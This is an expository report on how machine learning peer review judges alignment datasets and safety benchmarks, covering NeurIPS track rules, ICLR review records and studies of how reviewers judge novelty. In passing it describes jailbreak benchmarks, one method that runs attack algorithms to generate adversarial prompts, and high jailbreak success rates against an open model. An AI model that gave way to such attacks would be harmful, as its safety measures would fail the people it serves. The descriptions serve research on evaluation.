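# How machine learning peer review judges alignment datasets and benchmarks

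## What is submitted, who reviews it, and which reviews are public

Machine learning researchers, including those who build alignment datasets, publish mostly at annual conferences, which accept a paper only after other researchers have reviewed it anonymously. An alignment dataset is used to train an AI model to do what people intend and avoid harm, or to test whether it does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Reviewers of this work have to decide whether the dataset or benchmark is itself a research contribution.

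### The kinds of alignment data

Preference data consists of two or more model answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which is better or safer. *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research* (Sun, Shen and van der Schaar, 2025) lists one such dataset from 2019 with 60,000 comparisons and another from 2022 with 170,000. Safety training data pairs prompts, many of them harmful, with the answer a developer wants the model to give, such as a refusal or a safe partial reply. A safety benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. An agent test environment is a simulated website, office or computer in which a model acts through tools, with a check on whether it did anything unsafe.

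These kinds overlap a good deal. An environment can be used for both training and testing, and a benchmark paper usually includes new data. NeurIPS, one of the large conferences, reports that 84% of the papers accepted to its 2025 dataset track introduced a new dataset as part of a benchmark or evaluation.

### Where the papers go

The three big general conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Researchers also submit work on language models to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and to the newer Conference on Language Modeling (COLM).

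NeurIPS is the only one of the three with a long-running track for data. It opened the Datasets and Benchmarks (D&B) track in 2021 for work that often differed from a typical algorithm paper, and renamed it Evaluations and Datasets (E&D) in 2026. The track received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). Its papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers. A paper presenting an alignment dataset can go to either track, but not to both.

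ICLR has subject areas instead of a dataset track like the one at NeurIPS. Authors choose one primary area for each paper, and an alignment dataset fits at least two: "datasets and benchmarks", and the area for alignment, fairness, safety, privacy and societal considerations. In *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, forum user root (2025) counted 19,658 submissions, with 1,512 (7.7%) in the alignment area and 1,496 (7.6%) in the datasets area. The count is informal, but its total is close to the official 19,525.

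Neither number measures how many alignment datasets ICLR received. The alignment area also includes methods papers with no new data, such as those on private training, and most benchmarks in the other area presumably have little to do with safety. Some preference data will be filed under other areas, such as foundation models (3,962 submissions) or reinforcement learning (1,291). Studying how ICLR reviewers treat alignment data therefore requires searching several areas and sorting the papers by hand.

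### One paper's way through review

Authors submitting a benchmark of harmful requests to the E&D track in 2026 uploaded an anonymous paper, with at most nine pages of main text, to OpenReview, the website where most large machine learning conferences run their reviewing. They also named a contribution type, probably "Benchmark Design and Benchmark Analysis" for such a paper, and gave reviewers access to the data. The chairs may reject a submission without review (a "desk rejection") if it clearly misses the formal requirements. Authors and reviewers normally do not know each other's names, but NeurIPS makes an exception for papers centred on a dataset when removing names from the data release is not feasible for scientific or ethical reasons.

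Reviewers then bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to match papers with reviewers. Conflicts of interest limit the matching. Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), a shared institution or a joint research article within the last three years counts as a conflict.

The review period ran from 29 May to 25 June, and emergency reviews from 6 to 20 July. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) write in *PaperScorer*, a study of how well a model can predict acceptance from the paper alone, that a submission usually has three or four reviewers and a meta-reviewer. Consistent with this, ICLR 2026 had 76,139 reviews for 19,525 submissions, an average of just under four each.

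On the main-track form at NeurIPS, each reviewer summarises the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and rates its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 each. The reviewer then gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rates their own confidence from 1 to 5. The E&D track uses the same four criteria but has its own guidance on what they mean for data.

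Between 13 and 22 July, before the authors had seen anything, area chairs wrote a first meta-review. An area chair is the researcher who oversees a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. Under the main-track handbook, which the E&D track broadly follows, the area chair uses this meta-review to tell the authors that the objections look too large to repair, that the paper will probably get in, or that the outcome depends on a short list of questions. An area chair who lists questions should be ready to accept the paper if the authors answer all of them.

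The authors received the reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to reply, in at most 10,000 characters per review. They could report new results but could not upload a revised paper. Five days are enough to run a few more models on an alignment benchmark but hardly enough to recruit annotators and relabel a dataset, so objections that call for more model runs are much easier to answer than those that call for new labels.

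Authors, reviewers and the area chair discussed the paper together from 27 July to 3 August, and the reviewers and area chair continued without the authors for another week. Area chairs wrote their final meta-reviews between 10 and 17 August. Senior area chairs, who each oversee a group of area chairs, then compared the recommendations to keep standards reasonably consistent across area chairs before decisions went out on 24 September. An area chair may disagree with a unanimous panel of reviewers, but NeurIPS then expects a justification as thorough as a full review.

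In 2025 the D&B track had 2,680 reviewers, 281 area chairs and 41 senior area chairs, or about seven papers per area chair. ICLR 2026 had 1,634 area chairs (ICLR, 2026), with about twelve papers each.

Other conferences follow the same sequence but set different rules for the exchange between authors and reviewers. ICLR lets authors revise the paper while the discussion is open, and any logged-in reader may comment under their own name. ICML limits the exchange to three rounds (the authors' reply, the reviewer's follow-up, and the authors' follow-up) of up to 5,000 characters each. For the ACL conferences, a shared service called ACL Rolling Review collects the reviews, and a conference then decides whether to accept the paper.

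### Which records are public

ICLR is the most open of these venues. Its reviews become public as soon as authors receive them, which for ICLR 2027 was planned for 5 November 2026, about six weeks before decisions. Accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers all stay on OpenReview, eventually with their authors' names. ICLR warns first-time authors of this in its call for papers, which may well deter some weak submissions.

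At NeurIPS, the reviews, meta-reviews and discussion with the authors become public for accepted papers. Authors whose paper is rejected have two weeks after the decision to opt in, and if they do, the paper appears under their names and is marked as rejected. ICML began publishing reviews on similar terms in 2025. COLM's *Call for Papers* says that accepted papers will be published with their reviews and that rejected and withdrawn papers will not. All 418 papers in Paper Copilot's *COLM 2025 Venue Overview* were accepted. ACL Rolling Review also runs on OpenReview but does not make its reviews public.

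Few rejected authors at NeurIPS choose to make their reviews public. The counts below come from Paper Copilot's *nips statistics* and its ICLR page. The NeurIPS counts cover the main track, and the ICLR 2026 row differs slightly from the official totals.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Rejected papers on public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 12,345 | 3,218 | 176 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 4,035 | 201 |
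| ICLR 2025 | 11,672 | 3,703 | 4,911 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,809 | 5,343 | 8,452 |

In 2024, fewer than 2% of the NeurIPS submissions that were not accepted left a public record. This probably reflects embarrassment and plans to submit the paper elsewhere more than opposition to openness. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,115 of 1,860 authors at four conferences (60%) agreed to the release of their anonymous review scores. The two figures are not directly comparable, because NeurIPS asks authors to make a rejection public under their own names, and the survey's respondents had chosen to take part.

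### Selection bias in the public record

Suppose someone wants to know how often reviewers complain that a paper lacks baselines, the existing methods or datasets against which a new one is compared. Let *q*<sub>A</sub> be the share of accepted papers that draw the complaint and *q*<sub>R</sub> the share among all the others. Let *a* be the true acceptance rate and *w* the share of accepted papers in the public record. A count over the public record then misses the true frequency by

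(*w* − *a*)(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>R</sub>).

For NeurIPS 2024, the accepted share is 0.95 among papers with public reviews (*w*) and 0.26 among all submissions (*a*), so the error is about 70% of the gap between accepted papers and the rest. If the frequency were 40% for accepted papers and 80% for the rest, which are invented but not unrealistic values, the true frequency would be 70% and the public record would give 42%.

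Even this assumes that the rejected papers on record are typical, which is unlikely. An author who publishes a rejection has some reason to, perhaps high scores or a belief that the reviewers were wrong, so a sample of such papers will make reviewing look more arbitrary than it is.

Reweighting the counts would not fix a more basic problem. If the reviews all come from accepted papers, they show what reviewers complain about but not which objections lead to rejection, because every paper was accepted despite the objections to it. Finding that out requires both accepted and rejected papers, which is why Konan and colleagues chose ICLR. For other conferences, they had to guess which papers were rejected, so they labeled a preprint an "implied reject" if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings. They describe the resulting labels as noisier.

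About a quarter of ICLR submissions are withdrawn, often after the reviews are released, and a study that compares only accepted and rejected papers omits them. In 2025, withdrawn papers had the lowest average score, 4.1 on a scale up to 10, compared with 4.8 for rejected papers and 6.4 for accepted ones. ICLR (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 27.4%, which includes withdrawn papers in the total. Among papers that stayed until a decision, the rate was 39%.

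The site also shows only the latest scores, because OpenReview overwrites the earlier version when reviewers change their scores during the discussion, as Yang and colleagues point out. They saved snapshots through the 2024 and 2025 cycles to recover the changes. In the 2026 cycle, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs, and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset all scores to what they were before the authors replied, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair. Scores were related to acceptance much as in earlier years, but the 2026 scores cannot be used to tell whether a reply changed a reviewer's mind.

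ICLR authors can revise their papers during the discussion, so the version on the site today may already contain the baseline or extra annotation that a reviewer found missing. For most years, Konan and colleagues used the latest revision from the discussion period because anonymous copies were easiest to find in that form. They left out 2024 because only the final versions of accepted papers were available.

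Evidence on why reviewers reject alignment datasets comes mostly from ICLR, because the NeurIPS E&D track makes almost none of its rejections public. ICLR has no track with special rules for judging data, so datasets there compete with new algorithms. Its reviewers' reasons for rejecting a dataset may therefore not apply to NeurIPS reviewers who are given the E&D guidance.

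## The written rules for judging datasets and benchmarks

### Why NeurIPS opened a separate track

NeurIPS published very few papers about data before 2021. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (2021), the track's first chairs, Joaquin Vanschoren and Serena Yeung, estimated that fewer than five accepted papers a year proposed a new dataset, and that about ten more systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. In his 2025 slides, *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, Vanschoren counts 4 dataset papers and 10 benchmark papers among 1,903 accepted, less than 1% of the total.

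The chairs blamed this partly on incentives. A top result on a popular dataset helped a paper get accepted, while tests on lesser-known real-world data were harder to publish. They also blamed the reviewing rules, which suited algorithm papers. Authors had to hide their names, which is often impossible with data already online. Dataset papers also needed checks that algorithm papers did not, such as how the authors had collected the data, whether it was biased and whether it would stay available. According to Vanschoren's slides, most good dataset work had failed only because the data had to be hosted. Presumably the hosting page revealed who the authors were.

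NeurIPS (2021) promised that reviews for the new track would be as stringent as those of the main conference but better suited to data. Reviewers weighed the work's utility and quality, its documentation, the accessibility of the data, and ethics. Novelty was only one part of utility and quality, along with impact and relevance. Reviewers knew who the authors were. The track had two submission rounds that year, so authors rejected in the first could revise a dataset and resubmit about a month later if they addressed all the major objections.

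The track kept its own review form for some years. Under NeurIPS's *2023 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Reviewer Guidelines* (2023), reviewers answered separate questions on correctness (including whether the authors had built the dataset soundly), documentation and relation to prior work. The form had no question about originality itself. Reviewers had to say only whether the paper clearly explained how it differed from earlier contributions, which is much easier for a new preference dataset to satisfy than a test of originality.

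### Submissions and acceptance rates

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Main-track rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | – |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | – |
| 2023 | 987 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 1,820 | – | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | – | – | 24.5% |

The 2021 counts are from *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021), and the 2022 counts are from NeurIPS (2022). The later submission counts are from the NeurIPS track chairs' report on 2025, which gives an acceptance rate only for 2024.

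NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. NeurIPS's fact sheet (2025) gives the same totals and has no separate figure for the D&B track. A short University of Mannheim news item, *Two Papers accepted for NeuRIPS 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, mentions a 25% acceptance rate, but this may well be the rate for the whole conference.

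The track accepted about 460 submissions in 2024, a rate of 25%. At the 2022 rate of 36%, it would have accepted about 660. A given dataset paper may not have become that much harder to publish, because submissions had quadrupled in two years and the additional papers may have been weaker on average. But the drop was probably deliberate, since the track chairs describe the 2024 rate, half a percentage point below the main track's, as a first step in aligning the two.

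### The move toward main-track standards

The track had always aimed to be as stringent as the main conference. In 2024 and 2025, its chairs also adopted most of the main track's reviewing process. They worked with the main-track chairs to recruit reviewers and area chairs, and introduced the main track's revised scoring system and a joint scheme against late and careless reviews. According to NeurIPS (2025), the 2025 call for papers was the main-track call with three additions: single-blind submission, required dataset and benchmark code, and the track's own scope.

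The chairs gave two reasons for this. They wanted dataset papers to have the same reputation for quality as other NeurIPS papers, and they said many papers, especially on benchmarks and evaluation, could have gone to either track. If the standards differ, researchers have a reason to submit such a paper to the easier track.

The chairs noticed that scores in the D&B track were higher and closer together than in the main track, which made it hard to distinguish between papers with the same average. They suggest that datasets are technically wrong less often than algorithms, and that their value is more a matter of opinion, since a dataset that fills a gap for a small research area may be worth as much as one on a popular problem. In 2025 they therefore also had senior area chairs rank papers.

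Authors also have less time to respond to reviews than they once did. In 2022 the track had a longer reply period than the main conference, and NeurIPS credited the extra time with substantially improving many submissions. In 2023 authors and reviewers had four weeks for discussion, from 2 to 30 August. By 2026 the track followed the main-track calendar, which left twelve days from the release of reviews to the end of discussion with authors. Four weeks might have been enough time to relabel data, which the present schedule hardly allows.

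### The change of scope in 2026

When NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets, it also revised its description of the track's purpose. In its announcement, NeurIPS (2026) defines evaluation as the processes, practices, tools and resources "for making evaluative claims about AI/ML systems". An evaluative claim is a statement about a model that a dataset or benchmark is meant to support, such as "this model refuses harmful requests". The definition covers user studies, audits, metrics and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), as well as datasets and benchmarks.

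The chairs justify the change by arguing that disagreements in machine learning increasingly come from how researchers test models rather than from the models themselves, so they want papers about evaluation itself. A paper showing that a well-known safety benchmark ranks models differently under a different scoring rule is now fully in scope, even if it contains no new data. Authors could already submit audits of datasets in 2021, so this is partly a change of emphasis.

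The call for papers from NeurIPS (2026) also reversed one of the founding rules from 2021. Authors now hide their names by default and can show them only as an exception for some datasets. The chairs say they made the change because the scope is now broader, and a paper about metrics has no hosting page that would reveal its authors.

Authors now choose one of eight contribution types, five for evaluations and three for datasets. Alignment work can fall under several:

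- "Datasets and Data Resources" covers preference data and safety training data. It also includes reinforcement learning environments, so some agent test environments belong here.
- "Benchmark Design and Benchmark Analysis" covers new safety benchmarks and studies of how existing ones fail.
- "Human-Centered and Interaction-Based Evaluation" includes red-teaming. Authors must document approval by an ethics board or an equivalent and confirm that they paid participants fairly.
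- "Reproducibility, Auditing, and Stress-Testing of Evaluations" covers attempts to replicate or break an earlier result.

A submission's type is meant to help reviewers interpret the general criteria and is not a separate scoring scheme. NeurIPS tells reviewers to judge a paper as a whole, since many submissions span several types.

### The four criteria for datasets and for benchmarks

The E&D track uses the main track's four criteria. For the two types that matter most for alignment data, the reviewing guidelines explain the criteria as follows.

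| Criterion | Datasets and Data Resources | Benchmark Design and Benchmark Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Careful collection and curation, with support for every claim | Rigorous choice of tasks and items, with attention to saturation and overfitting |
| Clarity | The required documentation | Enough detail for another team to rerun the benchmark |
| Significance | The specific claims the dataset supports, with their assumptions and limits | A meaningful gap filled, or more reliable comparison between methods |
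| Originality | A domain, range of tasks or collection method that makes new evaluative claims possible | New tasks or a new set-up, or an analysis that reveals properties of existing benchmarks |

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Overfitting here means developers have tuned their models to the benchmark, so scores rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure.

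A dataset's significance and originality both depend on the evaluative claims it supports, and size is not a listed criterion. Suppose a team collects 100,000 new pairs of answers to harmful English prompts and labels them in the same way as several earlier collections. If the labels are excellent, the paper would do well on quality, but it would offer little originality unless the new pairs let researchers establish something they could not before. A much smaller set in a language that earlier safety datasets did not cover could support a new claim, for instance that a model refuses less reliably in that language than in English.

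The benchmark column counts a new task design as original in itself, which makes it look easier on this point. NeurIPS's mandatory checks for benchmarks also require a benchmark paper that introduces new data to satisfy the dataset column. This probably applies to most benchmark papers, since they usually come with new data. A new safety benchmark therefore has to be reproducible and fill a gap, and its authors have to explain what readers can conclude about a model from a high or low score.

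### No need to beat a baseline

Under the 2026 call, submissions "need not introduce a new model or outperform prior work". The reviewing guidelines repeat this for benchmarks and metrics. The rule makes sense for benchmarks because, unlike methods, they have no scores of their own to compare. A benchmark that every model fails is not better for that reason than one that half of them pass. A reviewer who demands an improvement over the state of the art is usually asking for a second paper, about a method that does well on the new benchmark.

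The rule matters for safety work because many of the field's most useful results reveal problems. A team may have no fix to offer after finding that models trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation carry them out when acting as agents. Under the E&D rules, the lack of a fix is not a reason to give the paper a low originality score.

A benchmark paper still has to show that its benchmark permits reliable comparison, which it can hardly do without testing a reasonable number of models. The rules therefore allow a reviewer to ask for two more models, but not for a new defence that outperforms existing ones.

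The guidelines for the dataset type do not repeat the sentence about baselines. The general statement in the call still applies to datasets, but authors who release training data face something close to a baseline requirement.

### Datasets as ends in themselves

NeurIPS tells reviewers that "datasets-as-endpoints don't meet the bar on their own". A dataset is an endpoint if the authors present the data without explaining what it is for and what someone could find out with it. Reviewers have to check that the authors state which evaluative claims the dataset supports, what assumptions those claims depend on and what limits them. The announcement's example is a large collection of data released without a problem setting, which would not give reviewers enough to assess.

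For test data, a few careful paragraphs may be enough. Training data is harder to justify, because people don't evaluate a model by looking at its training data. In the track's FAQ, NeurIPS (2026) says that training datasets are welcome if the work clearly demonstrates that they improve downstream evaluations, and names alignment as one of the properties that might improve. Authors must state the metrics and tasks that the data is meant to improve, and a dataset that only has "potential" is out of scope.

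Take a team that wants to publish 50,000 harmful prompts, each with a safe partial reply. To meet this requirement, the team would have to do roughly the following:

1. State the claim, for example that training on the data makes a model comply with fewer harmful requests without making it refuse more harmless ones.
2. Name a test for each half of the claim, such as one set of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.
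3. Train at least one model on the data and compare its results with those of the same model before training, or with a version trained on other data.
4. Set out the assumptions, such as that the scoring method recognises a harmful answer, and the limits, such as that all prompts are in English and none involves a long conversation.

The third step takes the most resources. It is compatible with the rule that nobody has to beat a baseline if the improvement is measured against the model before training, though the fit is awkward because any improvement requires a comparison. NeurIPS does not require new training data to outperform the best existing training data, although reviewers may well ask for that comparison, and a reader choosing between datasets would want it.

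The documents differ slightly on how much proof authors must provide. The announcement's key requirement is that authors explain how others should evaluate models trained on the data. The reviewing guidelines similarly tell reviewers to check whether the authors "clearly articulated" the claims. Only the list of questions and answers, which is written for authors, requires a demonstration. A reviewer who has read only the reviewing guidelines could reasonably accept a safety training dataset with a good explanation and no training run, while a stricter colleague could call the same paper out of scope. It is therefore safer for authors to prepare for the stricter reading.

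There is a good case for the rule, because models can now produce safety prompts and answers by the hundred thousand, and a reviewer cannot tell from a sample whether training on the whole set would help, do nothing or make a model refuse too much. Measuring the effect gives better evidence than arguing about the data's quality. NeurIPS also points out that the 2009 paper introducing ImageNet, the image collection that later became a standard test in computer vision, demonstrated the dataset's value in three tasks.

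The argument against this requirement is that some data is worth having before anyone has shown a gain from it. A record of how people from many countries disagree about which answers are harmful may be valuable mainly as a record. Its creators can still meet the requirement by presenting it as an evaluation tool for testing whose judgements a model follows, which the 2026 definition is broad enough to allow. The cost of a training run is a harder problem for a small group that can pay annotators but cannot afford much computing, although a run on a small model would seem to satisfy the wording.

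### The same paper in the main track

Researchers can also submit alignment data to the main track, where the written rules are more favourable to datasets than the D&B track's history might suggest. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track reviewing guidelines count "unique data" towards significance, and new tasks, problem framings and metrics towards originality. They also say that originality does not necessarily require an entirely new method.

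The main-track guidelines differ in what they leave out. They list five contribution types (general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, and negative results) but none for data, so most dataset papers would count as general. The guidelines state that theory papers need not outperform earlier work, but they don't state this for general papers. One of the general questions about significance is whether the submission handles a difficult task better than previous work did, so a reviewer who wants a dataset to improve on earlier work can find some support in the guidelines.

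The tracks differ more sharply on negative results. In the main track, a negative result has to be surprising, meaning that it contradicts a popular view, and the bar for significance and originality is high. In the E&D track, it has to be rigorous and yield some insight. Suppose a team shows in a careful experiment that a popular refusal benchmark's rankings change depending on which language model does the scoring. Many researchers already suspect this, which would count heavily against the paper as a negative result in the main track. The E&D track, however, recognises exposing a failure of existing practice as a form of originality.

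When authors are unsure which track to choose, NeurIPS advises them to consider their main contribution and how they would like reviewers to judge the paper. A new training method belongs in the main track even if the paper also releases preference data, while a new way of testing whether preference training worked belongs in the E&D track. Authors cannot switch tracks after submission. ICLR has no data track, so authors there do not have this choice.

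### What reviewers do with the rules

The written rules don't show how reviewers behave. The best evidence on that is a survey NeurIPS ran after the 2025 decisions, which 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered. Among the authors, 58% agreed that the year's new requirements for hosting and describing data had made reviews fairer or more thorough, and 25% said review quality needed to improve. One complaint from the dissatisfied authors was that reviewers valued methodological novelty over real-world impact, which is close to what the track's founders wanted to avoid in 2021. NeurIPS does not say how many authors made that complaint, and authors whose papers were just rejected are unlikely to be neutral about their reviewers.

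In a survey of the track's reviewers, 11% of respondents said they had not looked at the data directly and had judged the paper alone. Only about 6% of the reviewers took part, and careless reviewers were probably less likely to answer, so the true share may be higher. The guidelines call for scrutiny of how data is collected and curated, but a reviewer who has not opened a preference dataset cannot judge whether its labels make sense.

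Reviewers' inexperience is part of the problem. According to Vanschoren's slides, the track's original guidelines were written partly because most reviewers do not know how to review datasets and benchmarks. The slides also state that the hardest part was keeping the bar as high as in the main track, because the reviewers had less experience. Joint recruitment may have made this worse in some cases. *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience* (2025), a personal blog post, describes an area chair's surprise at being assigned to the D&B track many years after last working on datasets. That is one person's account, but NeurIPS also acknowledged after the 2025 cycle that its reviewers did not cover enough specialised fields.

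Reviewers had less guidance in 2025. The track chairs wrote afterwards that a paper should be impactful and scientifically relevant as well as correct, and that they hoped to describe these criteria better in future years. The 2026 guidelines are much more specific and give separate advice for each type of contribution. They also forbid any use of language models by E&D reviewers, after some authors complained in 2025 that reviews relied on AI-generated feedback.

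More specific rules mostly help authors during the discussion. A reviewer can still give a benchmark a low score because it does not beat anything, and may not state that reason. If the reviewer does state it, the authors can quote the guidelines in their reply, and the area chair then has written grounds to give the objection little weight.

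## How reviewers judge novelty

ICLR reviewers score a paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and give it an overall rating. The form has no score for originality, so reviewers discuss novelty in their written comments, where "novel" can refer to almost any part of a paper. For example, researchers can be right to call their safety benchmark novel because nobody has tested for a certain harm before, while a reviewer can be right that it isn't novel because it contains no new method.

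### What can be new about a dataset

Some safety benchmarks are new because of the risk they cover. *SocialHarmBench*, which ICLR accepted in 2026, consists of 585 prompts about political manipulation, propaganda, surveillance and similar harms, set in 34 countries. Its creators argue that earlier benchmarks tested these areas only sparsely. The benchmark uses a familiar test, which is whether a model refuses a harmful request.

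Other benchmarks test a known risk in a new setting. Researchers had studied jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety measures) mainly in chatbots. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) tests agents instead, which may do more damage than chatbots if misused.

A dataset can also be new in how its creators collected or organised it. Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) derived the categories of their benchmark, LJ-Bench, from criminal law. They based a structured set of crime concepts on the Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, and filled it in with Californian law. The law provides an outside standard for checking which crimes a benchmark omits, though the individual prompts may well resemble those in older benchmarks. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) mainly contributes a procedure for building benchmarks. The procedure runs existing attack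 algorithms on a few models to turn a small set of harmful questions into many adversarial prompts, then distils these into a benchmark that researchers can easily update.

A dataset can also be novel because it measures something new. Most safety datasets give each item one correct label, but *PluriHarms* (Li et al., 2026) measures how people differ in what they consider harmful. Safety models predicted these differing judgements significantly better with personalisation.

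Sometimes the data matters less than what it shows about models, and a reader can learn from the results without finding the prompts original. In *SocialHarmBench*, for example, attacks on Mistral-7B, an openly available model, succeeded up to 97–98% of the time in areas such as propaganda and historical revisionism.

A paper can make several of these claims at once. *SORRY-Bench*, an ICLR 2025 benchmark of refusals, has a taxonomy of 44 unsafe topics, with 440 instructions spread evenly across them. It adds 20 linguistic variations, such as other languages and dialects, and uses more than 7,000 human annotations to test whether a small model can score the answers as well as a large one. Making several claims is sensible because a reviewer who sees little new in another taxonomy may still value the study of scoring.

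None of these claims depends on a new training algorithm, the kind of novelty machine learning reviewers are most used to. A paper can be accepted without one, as *SocialHarmBench*, *AgentHarm*, *PluriHarms* and *SORRY-Bench* were at ICLR. It is harder to say how often such claims fail, because rejected benchmark papers presumably include them too.

### Novelty comments in ICLR 2026 reviews

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) studies whether language models can judge the novelty of research ideas. The researchers needed papers whose human reviewers agreed about their novelty, so they collected all ICLR 2026 submissions with their reviews and used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract every passage that affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. They then selected two groups of papers.

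| | High novelty | Low novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Accepted | Rejected |
| Average rating | Top 10% of the subject area, and at least 6 | Bottom 10% of the subject area, and at most 3.5 |
| Average contribution score | At least 3 | At most 2 |
| Comments on novelty | Positive from most reviewers, negative from none | Negative from most reviewers, positive from none |
| Papers | 154 | 145 |

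The extraction rules counted a comment as positive only if the reviewer stated that the contribution did not exist before, and as negative only if the reviewer judged the contribution itself as not new. Complaints about missing citations, small gains or missing comparisons did not count. A PhD student checked 50 of the passages without seeing the model's classification and agreed with it on 47.

Sternlicht and colleagues used ratings and decisions to select the 299 papers from the two extremes, and the papers are only about 1.5% of that year's submissions. The groups therefore cannot show whether praise for novelty raises a paper's chances of acceptance or how common such praise is. The counts combine all subject areas, with no separate figure for datasets or benchmarks. Because ICLR reset that year's reviews, the comments are mostly first impressions.

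The examples still indicate what reviewers will credit. One reviewer praised a paper on judging image quality for robots for defining a "completely new, critical, and timely research problem". Another was struck by a paper's use of historical archives, which are a new source of data rather than a new method. A third reviewer dismissed a system for detecting objects in 3D as "primarily procedural integration of existing components" with "no novel learning formulation or analytical insight". The "or" suggests that an insight could have made up for the missing formulation, which is encouraging for dataset papers because they can more easily offer an insight than a learning method.

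Whether a combination of existing techniques counts as new is less clear, and two readers can interpret the same sentence differently. One reviewer described a paper's contribution as a "novel combination and empirical validation of existing techniques" rather than a new method. Claude classified this as a criticism of the paper's novelty, while the PhD student read it as praise. The rest of the review supports Claude's reading, since the reviewer also wrote that the work could come across as "a large-scale engineering effort", but the first sentence alone could reasonably confuse authors.

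A related problem appeared when Sternlicht and colleagues gave the models earlier literature to compare ideas with. They inspected ten cases in which the literature changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. In one case, the model had judged an idea combining two concepts to be novel, as the human reviewers did. After seeing separate papers on each concept, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients", although none of those papers had combined them. A reviewer can call almost any benchmark unoriginal in this way, by finding its topic in one earlier paper and its scoring method in another.

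This experiment tested language models, but some reviewers use them too. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the detection company Pangram classified 21% of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and flagged reviews that a model had probably written. Detectors make mistakes, but a model very likely wrote some of that year's review comments on novelty.

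A reviewer who asks a model to judge novelty may not get a stable answer. Sternlicht and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two ideas was novel, with and without telling it that conference reviewers had found one of them novel and the other not. Its answer changed on 55.8% of the pairs that contained one human idea and one generated idea. They also told the models not to assume that a new algorithm is more novel than a new evaluation or dataset, presumably because they expected that bias.

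### How reviewers argue about novelty

Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the reasoning in an earlier study, *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*. They searched ICLR 2025 reviews for words such as "novel", "incremental" and "prior work", and chose the 200 papers whose reviews discussed novelty most. A language model marked the relevant sentences and a human annotator corrected its selection. The researchers dropped 18 papers with little real discussion of novelty, which left 182. ICLR had accepted 50 of these and rejected 81, and the other 51 had no decision, mostly because they were withdrawn. The study doesn't break the papers down by type of contribution, so it gives no share for datasets or benchmarks.

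From a close reading of the reviews, the lead author identified four patterns:

- Reviewers check the claimed difference from earlier work for themselves and do not simply accept the authors' account.
- Some judge the novelty of the paper as a whole, while others go through its contributions one at a time.
- Some look mainly for a new method and others at the whole system, and they adjust their expectations to how mature the field is.
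- They look for missing related work, and separate improvements in implementation from new ideas.

All four matter for safety benchmarks. A reviewer who judges contributions one at a time could credit the study of scoring in *SORRY-Bench* but give little credit to its taxonomy, while another who looks for a method might credit neither. And if reviewers expect more in a mature field, a jailbreak benchmark that would have seemed original in 2023 is less likely to seem original in 2026, even if it is better made than earlier ones.

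Reviewers often disagree about novelty. Afzal and colleagues found that human reviewers reached matching conclusions about novelty in 62.8% of cases and gave matching reasoning in 65.1%. If the only possible conclusions were "novel" and "not novel", random guesses would match half the time. The figures are approximate because GPT-4.1 compared the reviews using its own summaries of them. This also weakens the study's main result, a 75.3% match between the conclusions of humans and an automated system, because GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments too.

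Heavy discussion of novelty did not predict rejection. ICLR accepted 27% of the 182 papers, compared with 32% of all submissions that year, a gap that could easily arise by chance in a sample this size. One reason may be that reviewers often bring up novelty to praise it. Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026) analysed the reviews of 600 papers from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025 in *PRISM*, and found that 62% of the novelty claims in human reviews called the contribution novel. The 62% figure is rough, because experts who audited the extraction accepted only 42% of the extracted passages as real claims about novelty.

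Loc and colleagues also compared the claims with earlier literature and found that "novel" was easier to support than "not novel". This is because a search that finds no similar paper supports a claim of novelty, but showing that something is not new requires finding the paper that anticipated it. Reviewers sometimes find one, as in one of the ICLR 2026 examples, where a reviewer named a 2025 method, NEAT, and explained that both it and the submission replaced the same linear update with a nonlinear one. Authors can check and answer an objection like that, but when a reviewer only calls a benchmark incremental, they can do little except ask which earlier benchmark covers the same ground.

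### Three review records

The reviews of three ICLR papers illustrate how these judgements work in practice, though they are not a representative sample. The papers present a testbed for generating training data, a general benchmark and an alignment algorithm, so none of them is a safety benchmark.

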